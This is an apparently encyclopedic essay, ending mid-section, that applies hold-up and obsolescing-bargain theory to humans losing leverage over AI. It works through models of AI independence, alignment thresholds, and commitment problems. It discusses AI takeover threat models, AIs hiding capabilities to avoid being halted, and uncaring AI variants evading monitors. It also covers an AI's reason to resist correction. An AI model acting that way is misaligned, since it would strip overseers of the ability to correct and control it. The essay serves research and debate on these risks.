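# Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain as models of declining human leverage over AI

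## How a party loses leverage after a deal is made

Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain are two economic models of how a party can make a deal from a strong position and end up in a weak one. Hold-up theory grew out of work in the 1970s and 1980s on contracts between firms. It deals with investments that are worth a lot inside one business relationship but little outside it. An investor who has already paid for one may therefore have to accept worse terms. The obsolescing bargain comes from the study of multinational companies. A foreign company's terms with a government tend to worsen once the company has built its mine or oil field and the government has learned to manage without it.

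Both models bear on how people might lose leverage over artificial intelligence (AI). People supply AI systems with data, electricity, hardware, repairs and much else. If the systems come to need less from people, people will have less to bargain with, and it may matter a good deal whether they settled terms beforehand.

### What gives a party leverage

Two parties who can produce more together than apart have to agree on who gets what. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if bargaining fails. Neither party will accept less than that, so they bargain over what they can jointly gain beyond their disagreement payoffs. A party's leverage is what it can withhold from the other, or the losses it can impose on the other, if they don't reach an agreement.

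Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, point out that a party's resources are worth as much in a negotiation as the other side thinks they are, not as much as their owner thinks. Their value depends on how badly the other side wants them and what alternatives it would have if the talks failed. A party can therefore lose leverage while keeping everything it owns if the other side finds a substitute.

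Economists often assume that each party receives its disagreement payoff plus a fixed share of the joint gain, a rule that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. If the shares are equal, the total is V and the disagreement payoffs are a and b, the first party gets a + ½(V − a − b). Suppose two partners can earn 100 together, or 20 and 40 separately. The joint gain is 40, so they get 40 and 60. If the stronger partner then finds an alternative worth 60, the joint gain shrinks to 20 and they get 30 and 70. The weaker partner loses 10 even though its own alternative is still worth 20. Equal shares are only a convention, and real negotiators may divide the gain differently, but the weaker partner loses under any fixed shares that give both sides some of the gain.

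A sunk investment is spending that the investor cannot recover by walking away. A relationship-specific investment is worth much more inside one relationship than anywhere else. Investments are often both, but a surgeon's training is only sunk, since the surgeon cannot resell it but can use it at any hospital. A railway spur to a single factory is both sunk and specific, so its owner has reason to worry that the factory will offer worse terms next year.

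A contract signed in advance may not protect a party from losing leverage, because most contracts are incomplete. They leave some future events or actions unsettled, or settle them in terms that no court can verify. These gaps leave room for renegotiation, which means changing agreed terms after circumstances or bargaining positions have changed.

### A worked case of hold-up

A seller has a machine worth $10,000 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. The seller can spend $8,000 adapting it to the buyer's needs, which raises its value to the buyer to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from an earlier laboratory experiment with human subjects.

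The two sides settle the price only after the seller has decided whether to adapt the machine. If they split the value equally, an unadapted machine sells for 5 and an adapted one for 11. The 8 spent on adapting does not affect the price, because the seller has already spent it and will not get it back if the talks fail. Adapting would therefore raise the price by 6 but leave the seller with 3 instead of 5. A seller who foresees this does not adapt the machine, and the net gain of 4 is lost.

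The buyer also loses from this. It gets 5 from the unadapted machine, but any firm price between 13 and 17 for an adapted one would have left both sides better off. At 15, each would have had 7. The buyer would be willing to promise 15 in advance, but the seller knows that once it has adapted the machine, the buyer does better by reopening the price. Reopening the price in this way is called hold-up, which means using the other side's sunk, relationship-specific investment to force worse terms on it.

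Why not write the 15 into a contract? In the game that Yao and colleagues describe, the buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the machine but no court can verify it, so the parties cannot make the price depend on it. A flat price of 15 fails too. The seller would collect it for the unadapted machine, worth only 10, and a buyer who expects that will not sign. (An option to buy at a fixed price can work, if the buyer cannot let it lapse and then haggle.)

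The outcome depends heavily on who has more power to set the price. If the buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the seller does worse than under an equal split. The buyer offers 1, and the seller accepts because that leaves it at −7 rather than −8. The buyer would offer about the same for an unadapted machine, so adapting earns the seller nothing extra. If the seller sets the price, it charges 22 and clears 14, compared with 10 if it had not adapted, so it adapts. Between these extremes, the seller needs at least two-thirds of the extra 12 to cover the cost of adapting.

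The outcome also depends on how much of the investment is sunk. If the seller could strip out the adapted parts and sell them elsewhere for 5 after the deal collapsed, its disagreement payoff would be 5, and an equal split of the remaining 17 would bring its price to 13.5. Subtracting the cost of 8 leaves 5.5, slightly more than the 5 from doing nothing, so the seller goes ahead with the adaptation.

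Grout (1984) worked out the general version in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, for a firm that buys equipment and a union that bargains over wages. If the union has any power and there is no binding contract, the firm invests less than it would with one. It behaves as though capital cost more than its purchase price, and this implicit cost rises with the union's power. Under the splitting rule used above, if equipment costs p, resells for r, and the union takes a share β of the joint gain, the implicit cost is r + (p − r)/(1 − β). For the machine, which costs 8 and has no resale value, an equal split makes the implicit cost 16, more than the 12 that adapting would add. With a resale value of 5, the implicit cost is 11, and the investment is worth making. If the firm could resell the equipment for everything it paid, the implicit cost would equal the purchase price,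 and the union's power would not deter investment.

Grout's most surprising result is that a union with enough power does worse without binding contracts than with them, while a weaker union does better. The threshold depends on the firm's profit function. A strong union takes a large share of the business, but the firm has invested less in it. The machine example follows the same pattern, with the buyer in the union's place. Under a binding contract the two sides would share 14, the adapted machine's value of 22 less the cost of 8. A buyer whose share is just under a third would get about 4.7 of that. Without a contract it gets about 7.3, because the seller still finds it worthwhile to adapt and bears the whole cost. A buyer whose share is half would get 7 under the contract but gets only 5 without one, because the seller no longer adapts. A party with strong bargaining power may therefore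 have good reason to want a contract that limits its use of that power.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian gave the classic statement of the idea, before Grout's algebra, in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). They credited the economist Oliver Williamson with pathbreaking work on opportunism between trading partners, and Victor Goldberg with an analysis of what Goldberg called the "hold up" problem in government regulation.

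Their example is a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the press. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment almost to $3,500, because the owner has no better customer. That puts $2,000 a day at risk. Without the second publisher, the owner could at best move the press elsewhere and earn $1,000 a day beyond its running costs, so the amount at risk would rise to $3,000.

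Competition before the deal does not protect the press owner, because however many owners bid for the work, the winner has only one or two possible customers once the press is installed. The newspaper is also vulnerable. It needs its press every day, so the press owner can invent breakdowns or high maintenance bills to get more than $5,500. Even a clear and enforceable contract may not stop this, because a few days without a press can cost a newspaper more than a lawsuit would recover. Klein and colleagues used these risks to explain why newspapers generally own their presses. Book publishers generally do not, because they can wait for a press and use one anywhere in the country.

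Some of the damage from hold-ups comes from precautions against them. A publisher that fears a hold-up may pay for standby equipment it would not otherwise want, and investors may choose less specialized assets to avoid being trapped. Klein and colleagues thought it too expensive for a contract to provide for every contingency, and noted that some contingencies are unknown when the parties sign.

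### The obsolescing bargain

In a footnote, Klein and colleagues called the relevance of all this to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious". Raymond Vernon had given the best-known account of such investments seven years earlier, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). According to *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), the book presented the main results of a Harvard research project on multinational enterprises that Vernon coordinated. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) traces Vernon's idea to the economist Charles Kindleberger, who suggested in 1969 that the government of the country where a foreign firm invests (the host state) might tend to gain bargaining strength over time. Vernon developed this suggestion and named it the obsolescing bargain.

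A host country and a foreign company start out needing each other. The country has ore but lacks the know-how or the capital to mine it, and the company has both. In Thomas and Worrall's account, any deal must let the company at least recover the cost of its capital and leave the host at least as well off as if the ore stayed in the ground. Within that range, Vernon's model has the first bargain favor the company, which can usually invest elsewhere.

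In a hypothetical example that ignores interest, a company builds a mine for $500 million. The mine then earns $200 million a year, after running costs, for ten years. If the company spent the same money in another country, it would earn $50 million a year, just enough to recover its investment over the ten years. The company and the host government split every joint gain equally and can renegotiate at any time.

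| Stage (all figures in $ million a year) | Company's payoff if talks fail | Host's payoff if talks fail | Company receives | Host receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company builds | 50 | 0 | 125 | 75 |
| Mine built, host cannot run it | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Host could run it at 60% of full earnings | 0 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Host could run it at 90% of full earnings | 0 | 180 | 10 | 190 |

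The company's income falls for two separate reasons. The first is that it has sunk its capital. Before building, it could threaten to take its $500 million elsewhere, and the host had to match the $50 million a year that this would bring. After building, it can't move the shafts and the smelter, so it loses that threat and its income drops from $125 million to $100 million. This is the hold-up already described, with the host state as the buyer. Eden, Lenway and Schuler, in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe the company's assets as turning into hostages.

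The other reason is that the host learns to run the mine. Its engineers work there, its officials get to know the industry, and local firms develop that could take over. Once the host could earn 60 percent of the full 200 alone, the company's contribution is worth only 80 a year, and the company's half of that is 40. The company no longer recovers its capital, and it would not have built the mine if it had expected 40 from the start. As the share the host could earn alone approaches 100 percent, the company's income approaches zero.

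A party loses leverage when the other side learns to do its work, even if it has no sunk investment. For example, the mining company could be replaced by consultants who bring only their expertise, own no part of the mine and have no other client. Their fee starts at 100 a year, falls to 40 when the host can do 60 percent of the work, and then falls to 10, although nobody has seized anything from them.

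Moran (1974), in *The Evolution of Concession Agreements in Underdeveloped Countries*, an article on agreements over natural resources, gives three reasons why the early terms favor the foreign company. The company has a near-monopoly of the skills needed to get a large operation running, the host may know little about industry practice or international tax and accounting, and both sides make heavy allowance for the risk that the project will fail. If half of all such mines failed, each successful one would have to cover the cost of a failed one as well as its own for the company to break even. Once the ore is flowing, people forget the mines that failed, and almost every large concession looks far too generous to the foreigner. Eden and colleagues add that large profits sent home to the parent company strengthen this impression. Part of the pressure to reopen terms therefore comes from a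 changed view of what was fair, and would exist even if bargaining power had stayed the same.

A written agreement protects the mining company less than it would protect a seller of machines, because the host is sovereign. Thomas and Worrall treat contracts between a company and a foreign state as practically impossible to enforce in court. The host may also not need to break its word openly when it can raise taxes or attach new conditions, which are milder forms of outright expropriation.

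A company's loss of leverage is not inevitable. Eden and colleagues report that scholars expect less of it in manufacturing, where investments tend to be smaller and easier to move and know-how is harder to copy. In Eden's summary of Vernon's last book, from 1998, host governments ask companies after entry, "What have you done for me lately?" A company that keeps bringing in new technology, products or access to export markets can keep the host dependent and so keep its leverage. In the mine example, the host would never reach 60 percent because what counts as 100 percent would keep changing.

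### People in the investor's place

When these models are applied to AI, people are in the position of the mining company and AI is in that of the host state. The comparison assumes that an AI, or a population of AI systems, pursues its own aims and could refuse to cooperate. People have already provided, and continue to provide, the knowledge in their writing, the data they generate, and the data centers and power that AI runs on. They expect a large share of what AI produces in return, and the fear is that they will later be unable to insist on it.

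Both of the mining company's troubles have a counterpart in human dealings with AI, but they are not equally important. Some of what people contribute is sunk in the strict sense, because nobody can take knowledge back out of a trained system, just as a company cannot un-teach the engineers it has trained. Money put into infrastructure such as a data center is also hard to recover, but people can switch the data center off as long as they control the site, which gives them leverage that the owner of an abandoned mine shaft does not have.

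Much of the rest is continuing work, such as generating electricity, making chips, repairing machines, doing research and granting legal permission. These services resemble the skills of the mining company's staff. They give people leverage as long as AI cannot supply them itself, and people lose that leverage as it learns to. Learning therefore matters more than sunk capital in this comparison. Like the consultants at the mine, people could lose most of their bargaining position without having made any sunk investment.

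AI independence is the fraction of its full productivity that an AI, or an AI population, would retain without human cooperation. It corresponds to the host's 60 or 90 percent. Suppose people and AI produce 200 together, people alone would produce 20, and the two sides split the gain from cooperating equally. If AI independence is zero, people receive 110. At 60 percent, AI could produce 120 alone, so the gain from cooperating falls to 60 and people receive 50. At 90 percent, cooperation adds nothing, and people receive only the 20 they could produce by themselves. Even that figure assumes that AI does not interfere with their production. Leverage includes the ability to harm the other side, and an AI able to take land, energy or materials from people could push their disagreement payoff below 20.

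One limit of the comparison is that hold-up theory is mainly about investments that never happen, while the worry about AI is chiefly about who ends up with what. Klein and colleagues stressed that opportunism probably wastes resources as well as shifting wealth from one party to another. But if the seller fails to see the danger, adapts the machine, and then has to take 1 for it, the seller loses 7 and the buyer gains 21. Together they have 14, which is 4 more than the unadapted machine would have given them. By the usual economic standard of total gain, this is the best possible outcome, even though it is ruinous for the seller. People who build AI without securing terms could end up in the seller's position, in a world that is richer overall.

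The same difference affects what counts as a remedy. A contract only has to make the investment worthwhile to cure hold-up. A binding price of 13.1 would be enough to get the machine adapted, but it would leave the seller with 5.1, barely more than the 5 it could have had for doing nothing. A similar arrangement with AI would solve the hold-up problem without giving people much of what they hope to get from AI.

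The other limit of the hold-up model is that its parties still need each other. A buyer who demands a lower price still wants that particular machine and gets nothing if the seller refuses, so the seller can hold out for 11 under an equal split. The press owner can likewise threaten the publisher. A highly independent AI would have no such reason to come to terms, which makes it more like Vernon's host state, which can learn to do without the investor. Yet even a host that could run the mine alone may want the company's next technology or its access to export markets, and Eden and colleagues say both can keep a bargain from decaying. A fully independent AI would, by definition, lose no output by doing without people.

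## The view that terms should be fixed while AI still needs people

If people will lose leverage over AI once it no longer needs them, they have a reason to settle terms before then. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, develops the most exact version of this argument, using a model of bargaining between people and AI. Biologists call a relationship mutualistic when both partners do better than they would without each other. Some people hope advanced AI will stay in such a relationship with us because each side needs the other. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, for instance, has written that people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power. Mohseni asks how long being needed will protect people and what would have to replace that protection.

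Earlier work on bargaining between people and AI was mostly about whether they would fight. Mohseni finds that people could willingly agree to a peaceful bargain and still be worse off than if AI had never existed.

### The parts of the model

The two parties are the human population and the AI population, and they divide one unit of resources between them.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | People's share of the resources. AI gets the other 1 − x |
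| s | How productive resources are in human hands, where 1 is the level before AI |
| xₕ | The share people need to be as well off as before AI |
| x̄ | The smallest share that keeps human labor, institutions and infrastructure going |
| κ | AI capability, meaning how much AI achieves toward its own goal with one unit of resources |
| θ | AI independence, from 0 to 1 |
| γ | The cost people can impose on AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most AI could produce |
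| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails |
| p | AI bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |
| α | Alignment, the weight AI gives to people's payoff as against its own goal |

People's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. The payoff rises with x, but more slowly as x grows. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so the pre-AI baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, people reach that baseline when 5x equals 1, so they need only a fifth of the resources.

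AI produces κ(1 − x) toward its goal if people get at least x̄, and only a fraction θ of that if they get less. Its payoff is (1 − α) times this output plus α times people's payoff. If α is zero, AI gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply. The model requires only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, whatever goes on inside them, and that these goals can differ from what their developers intended.

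Bargaining power here covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit, which the disagreement payoffs leave out.

### What people can get for their cooperation

Suppose an AI doesn't care about people at all and they can't impose costs on it. If it keeps all the resources and works alone, it produces θκ. If it gives people a share x large enough to keep them working, it produces (1 − x)κ. It therefore gains from sharing only if x is less than 1 − θ, which is its dependence on people. People are better off than at the pre-AI baseline only if x is more than the share they need. Both can gain only when the AI's dependence is larger than both the share people need and x̄, which is 0.05 in the examples that follow.

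With resources five times as productive in human hands and an AI capability of 10, the figures are as follows.

| AI independence | AI output alone | AI output if it pays people 0.2 | Most that AI would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

In this example, at an independence of 0.5, any share between 0.2 and 0.5 makes both sides better off. Deals that benefit both sides are possible only below an independence of 0.8. At 0.9, AI would lose by giving people the share they need. It would give them at most 0.1, which leaves them with a payoff of 0.39, about three-fifths of what they had before AI. At full independence, people add nothing, and AI could have used every unit they hold.

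Capability makes no difference to this result. If it were 100 instead of 10, every output figure in the table would be ten times as large and AI would make the same choices. AI can be a good partner for people if it needs them for half its output, but not if it needs them for only a tenth, however capable it is.

Some economists find comparative advantage reassuring. It is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Mohseni accepts that this gives people something to contribute, so AI is not fully independent, but adds that people's contribution must also be worth more than the resources they need. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that the textbook arithmetic assumes everyone's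 labor will continue to exist, whereas a horse's work may not be worth the hay it eats.

Competition between AIs would help people only to a limited extent. If several AIs bid for human partners, they push people's share up to 1 − θ, where θ is the AI's independence. At that share, the winning AI gains nothing by winning. If independence is 0.9, people still get only 0.1. People also have to avoid undercutting one another, so it matters who controls the inputs that AI needs.

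People also have leverage if they can impose losses on AI. They can then stay above their baseline only if the share they need is less than AI's dependence on them plus the loss they can impose, or xₕ < (1 − θ) + γ. If that share is 0.2, they would have to be able to impose a loss of more than a tenth of AI's maximum output when its independence (θ) is 0.9, and more than a fifth when it is fully independent.

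That fraction is hard to maintain. Suppose people could destroy 3 units of AI output, however capable AI became. This would be 30 percent of the maximum at a capability of 10, which is enough even against a fully independent AI, but 3 percent at a capability of 100, which is far too little. People's ability to destroy output would have to grow along with AI's capability. Even a threat that worked would not make the relationship mutualistic, since an AI that paid people only under threat would be better off if they did not exist.

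### Why a willing bargain can leave people worse off

People may not get a good deal even when one is available. Bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement payoff. If AI takes resources from them, whether in a fight or in ordinary competition, this payoff falls below the pre-AI baseline. In the model, it is (1 − δ) times the baseline.

Under Nash's rule with unequal weights, the two sides settle on the share that maximizes the human gain to the power 1 − p times the AI gain to the power p, where each gain is measured from that side's disagreement payoff. Suppose that AI independence is 0.5 and that people would lose half their baseline if talks failed, leaving them with 0.316. If bargaining power is equal, people get a share of about 0.24 and a payoff of 0.70, so they are better off than before AI. If AI's bargaining power is 0.85, their share is 0.13 and their payoff is 0.48. As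 AI's bargaining power approaches 1, their payoff falls toward 0.316. AI needs people for half its output in all three cases, yet people are worse off than before AI whenever its bargaining power is above about 0.64.

People accept 0.48 because the alternative is 0.316. For the same reason, the mining company accepted worse terms after it had dug its shafts. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people the higher of their disagreement payoff and the minimum that keeps them working.

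The chance to make a good deal may therefore end well before AI stops needing people. Mohseni traces one illustrative path along which AI becomes more capable, more independent and stronger in bargaining, while people lose more if the parties fail to agree. Resources are three times as productive in human hands, so people need a third of them. A deal that benefits both sides exists until independence reaches about 0.67, but the bargain the parties strike drops below people's baseline at about 0.34. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. A deal good for both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but bargaining without alignment produced one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities, but the gap between them shows how much the outcome depends on bargaining power.

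### How much alignment would have to replace leverage

Once AI is fully independent and people cannot make it worse off, they stay above their baseline only if AI cares about them. Leaving people a share of 0.2 reduces AI's output by 0.2κ and gives people 0.632. If α is how much AI cares about people, AI gains from this only if α × 0.632 is more than (1 − α) × 0.2κ, which means α must be more than 0.2κ / (0.2κ + 0.632).

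At a capability of 10, the bound is 2/2.632, or 0.76, which means AI has to value a unit of human payoff about 3 times as much as a unit of its own output. At a capability of 100, the bound is 20/20.632, or 0.97, and the ratio is about 32. These bounds hold whatever rule the parties use to divide the gains. If AI has all the bargaining power, it chooses the share it likes best, and the required alignment rises to 0.84 at a capability of 10 and 0.98 at 100.

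These numbers are meaningful only within the model, because the value of α depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs. Mohseni warns against reading much into a figure such as 0.9. The important result is that, in any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, provided that AI's appetite for resources keeps growing too.

Alignment may also be weaker than it looks. An AI could learn to care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare that only partly tracks it. If half of that measure varies with people's payoff and the other half is constant, a nominal alignment of 0.9 has the same effect as one of 0.82.

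Alignment is not certain to last either, because an AI that cares about people gives up resources to them. An aligned variant that leaves people 0.2 of the resources keeps 0.8, while an uncaring variant keeps everything unless someone catches it. If variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, the uncaring ones take over unless the chance of detection, multiplied by the fraction of resources they lose when caught, is at least 0.2. Monitors who catch half of them and take half their resources impose an expected loss of 0.25, which is enough. If the monitors catch only 30 percent and still take half their resources, the expected loss is 0.15, and the uncaring variants spread. Monitors here include developers who retire a bad model and customers who abandon it. People who hoped alignment could replace their leverage would therefore still need some power over AI to keep it aligned.

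### The loss from a promise that AI cannot make

The most direct case for acting early comes from a two-period version of the model. People and AI first strike a bargain based on their current bargaining power. People then decide whether to halt AI development, which keeps that bargain in place, or to let AI become more capable and independent and then bargain again. They halt if the second bargain would give them less than the first.

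Mohseni's numerical example starts with an AI that has a capability of 2, an independence of 0.2 and little bargaining power. If the AI doesn't care about people, the first bargain gives people about 62 percent of the resources and a payoff of 0.84, while the AI produces 0.76. If development continues, the AI's capability rises to 100, resources become ten times as productive in human hands as before AI, and people would lose 80 percent of their baseline if bargaining failed. If the AI also becomes fully independent, it has no reason to agree to any share for people, and they end up with their disagreement payoff of 0.13. People foresee this, so they halt development.

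Both sides lose from this. If AI could bind itself to leave people a fifth of the resources in the second period, people would have 0.86 instead of 0.84 and AI would have 0.80 instead of 0.76. AI would gain from making this promise in the first period but would have no reason to keep it in the second. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later.

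People who halt AI development are like the seller who does not adapt the machine. If they did not foresee the second bargain, or could not stop development, they would be more like the seller who adapts it without a binding price.

Partial alignment can make wasteful halts more common. Mohseni varied AI's later independence and bargaining power across a grid of values. With no alignment, people halted at a loss to both sides in 65 percent of cases. With an alignment of 0.8, they did so in 86 percent. A partly aligned AI gives people all the resources in the first period, which leaves them more to protect, but it doesn't care enough to give them as much later. The figure fell to 43 percent at an alignment of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998, where people could trust the AI without a binding promise.

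### Building commitments while people can still halt

Mohseni advises people to build devices that commit AI to future terms, and to do so while they can still halt its development. A device built later would have to bind an AI that might be able to outthink whoever enforces it, and its terms would reflect each side's bargaining strength at that time. In the two-period example, any promised share between about 0.19 and 0.99 would leave both sides at least as well off as a halt, so people could hold out for far more than the minimum. Once AI is independent and development can no longer be undone, an uncaring AI would not accept any share.

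In the meantime, Mohseni wants people to keep their ability to leave AI worse off, and to track how much of the labor, chips and power AI uses still depends on people. Capability tests alone would not measure this dependence, and an AI that expects people to halt it for being too capable has a reason to hide what it can do.

The model assumes that people can halt in the first period, but they could lose this ability. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe theories in which people hand over so many decisions that they eventually lack the skills, institutions and political standing to take them back. They add that there is no widely accepted measure of this erosion. People might therefore miss their chance to set terms without noticing.

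Mohseni leaves open how a commitment device would work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists some ways AIs might one day bind themselves, including tools for inspecting a model's inner workings, which could let others verify a commitment, and handing future decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. These methods are still candidates for development, so fixing terms early depends partly on starting this research early.

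The research organization Forethought makes a different argument for early deals in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), one that doesn't depend on anyone's leverage declining. It mainly concerns the United States and China, each of which might use AI to gain a decisive advantage over the other. Suppose each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and otherwise gets 1. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, this gamble is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 100 units, and they would both much rather agree on 5,000 each. Once one side's chance of winning rises above about 92 percent, it refuses an even split. On average, the gain from a deal shrinks as the parties learn who is likely to win.

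The same reasoning could apply to people and AI while neither knows how strong AI will become. But the two great powers in this example are drawn to an even split only because both dislike risk. An AI that cared equally about every additional unit would value a 50% chance of 10,000 units the same as a guaranteed 5,000, so it would have little to gain from certainty.

### What the model takes for granted

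Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, that the losses people can impose shrink relative to what AI can produce, that AI's bargaining power rises, and that people lose more from a failure to agree. Mohseni works out what follows from these changes but doesn't show that they will happen. AI could end its dependence on people by learning to do all their work and using robots to run the whole supply chain for computing. But if new tasks for people keep appearing, the dependence might not end. The condition for a good exchange would hold either way, but there would be less reason to hurry if the dependence lasted.

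The claim that AI would need nearly perfect alignment depends on a further assumption, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As AI becomes more capable, the value it places on one more unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value people place on that unit when they have the share they need. In settings with high independence, high AI bargaining power and large losses to people from disagreement, Mohseni found that the median required alignment was 0.98 if the value of AI's goal grew with capability and 0.51 if it did not.

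Those who accept the premise argue that a single open-ended desire is enough to make an AI's wants as a whole unlimited, even if some of them can be satisfied. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with a person who wants only so much oxygen but would always like to make the world better. Yudkowsky adds that companies train AI to be persistent because persistent systems solve harder problems, and that a company whose AI was content with a small solar panel in the woods would regard it as a failure and build another.

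Developers might instead be able to limit AI's appetite for resources deliberately. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs so that each additional unit of resources matters less to them than the one before. An AI without this trait would demand more than half the universe to cooperate if it thought it had an even chance of taking over the universe. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that a strongly risk-averse AI would settle for about $394, even if it thought it had only a 51 percent chance of being paid.

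This weakens the premise of insatiable goals but gives people another reason to act early. The AI accepts the $394 because it thinks payment is slightly more likely than a successful rebellion. If it were 99 percent sure of winning and 98 percent sure of being paid, no sum would be large enough. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend making deals with AIs that are not yet certain they would win and paying them to reveal any misalignment and help align their successors.

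Early experiments suggest that training can instill some of this risk aversion. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model on gambles with low stakes and then tested it on astronomically high ones. It chose the safe, cooperative option 2.45 percent of the time before training and about 65 percent afterwards. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if that description were always in front of them. Two models from Google's Gemma family took on the character almost fully, while two from the Qwen family did so much less. The larger Gemma model also turned down gambles it should have taken when the choices were close.

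These tests show that training can change a model's stated appetite for resources, which counts against treating insatiable goals as inevitable. But in Zhang and colleagues' results, about a third of the answers at the highest stakes were still not the safe one. All the tests also used hypothetical choices, so they don't show that the change would survive in an AI with a real opportunity to seize resources.

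### Whether growth would make people cheap to keep

AI might make the economy so productive that people need only a tiny share of it. If resources become fifty times as productive in human hands instead of five, people need a share of only 0.02. An AI that doesn't care about them could then still gain from paying that share until its independence reached 0.98, if so small a share were enough to keep them working. Growth also reduces the minimum alignment people need. At a capability of 100, the minimum would fall from 0.97 to 0.76, which was the minimum at a capability of 10 with a fivefold gain.

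Mohseni accepts this, and agrees that the required alignment stays below a fixed limit if human productivity keeps pace with AI capability. But a fully independent AI that cares nothing for people still loses by leaving them even 0.02. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare the sunlight that reaches Earth, less than a billionth of the Sun's output, to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Being able to afford it easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay.

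Mohseni also doubts that people's needs can keep shrinking. People require land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount of resources. Growth is therefore a good reply to the claim that only a nearly perfectly aligned AI would provide for people, but a poor one to the claim that AI must care about them at least a little.

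### Whether an independent AI would leave people alone

An AI that gains nothing from people may also have little reason to harm them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion beneath it, argues that harming people becomes easier as they lose influence, but also less important. Hunter-gatherers, for instance, rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans today. Barnett also considers wild animals, which people harm by clearing forests, but gives reasons to expect better for people. They can negotiate and make agreements, they might enhance their own abilities, and AIs might protect weaker agents in case they one day become weaker themselves. Barnett expects that people would end up no worse off than if AIs had never existed, but admits to not having fully defended this.

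Mohseni replies that once AI neither needs people nor cares about them, the relationship stops being mutualistic, however peaceful it is. Whether people are then worse off than before AI is a separate question, which depends on δ, the fraction of their earlier payoff they lose without an agreement. If AI takes nothing from them, δ is zero and they keep their 0.632. Settling terms early would still matter then, but only for getting a share of what AI adds.

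The disagreement is therefore about whether AI would want what people have. AI could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. An AI with insatiable goals would want all of these. One with limited goals might not, and Mohseni agrees with Barnett that such an AI would have little reason to harm people who care only about consumption.

People may also want to be able to correct AI, and even an AI with limited goals has a reason to resist that. Mohseni's condition for an AI to accept correction is that its alignment must be at least ρg / (ρg + c), where ρ is the chance that people use their control to correct it, g is how far it achieves its goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is the weight people put on having control. If ρ is 0.5, g is 0.8 and c is 0.4, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.5, however capable it is. If people were certain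 to correct it, it would need 0.67, because it would have more to lose by letting them.

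## The view that early promises will not bind a stronger party

Mohseni's advice to settle terms early depends on finding a mechanism that will still hold AI to those terms once it is stronger. A more pessimistic view is that terms bind AI only as far as people have the leverage to enforce them. On this view, people should expect little from promises and focus on keeping leverage, for instance by staying able to shut AI systems down or to withhold the resources they run on.

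The theory behind this view comes from the study of war, because no court can hold a government to its word.

### Why a weakening side may act before it weakens

War is puzzling if governments are rational. It destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why they may still fail to agree. One is that each side may have secrets about its strength or resolve and a motive to bluff about them. The other is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has secrets.

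In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize that renews every period. The rising state announces a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 per period and both states value next period's prize at 0.9 of today's. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.2 chance from the next period on, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 1.

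If the declining state fights today, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5. If it waits, fighting will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1, and the rising state will offer it just enough to match that. The rising state can add at most the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9. The declining state attacks because this is less than 5.

In general, a declining party acts now if what it can win now exceeds the whole of today's prize plus the discounted value of its weaker position tomorrow. If its chance of winning is w today and v tomorrow, the discount factor is d and fighting costs k, the condition is:

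w/(1 − d) − k > 1 + d × (v/(1 − d) − k)

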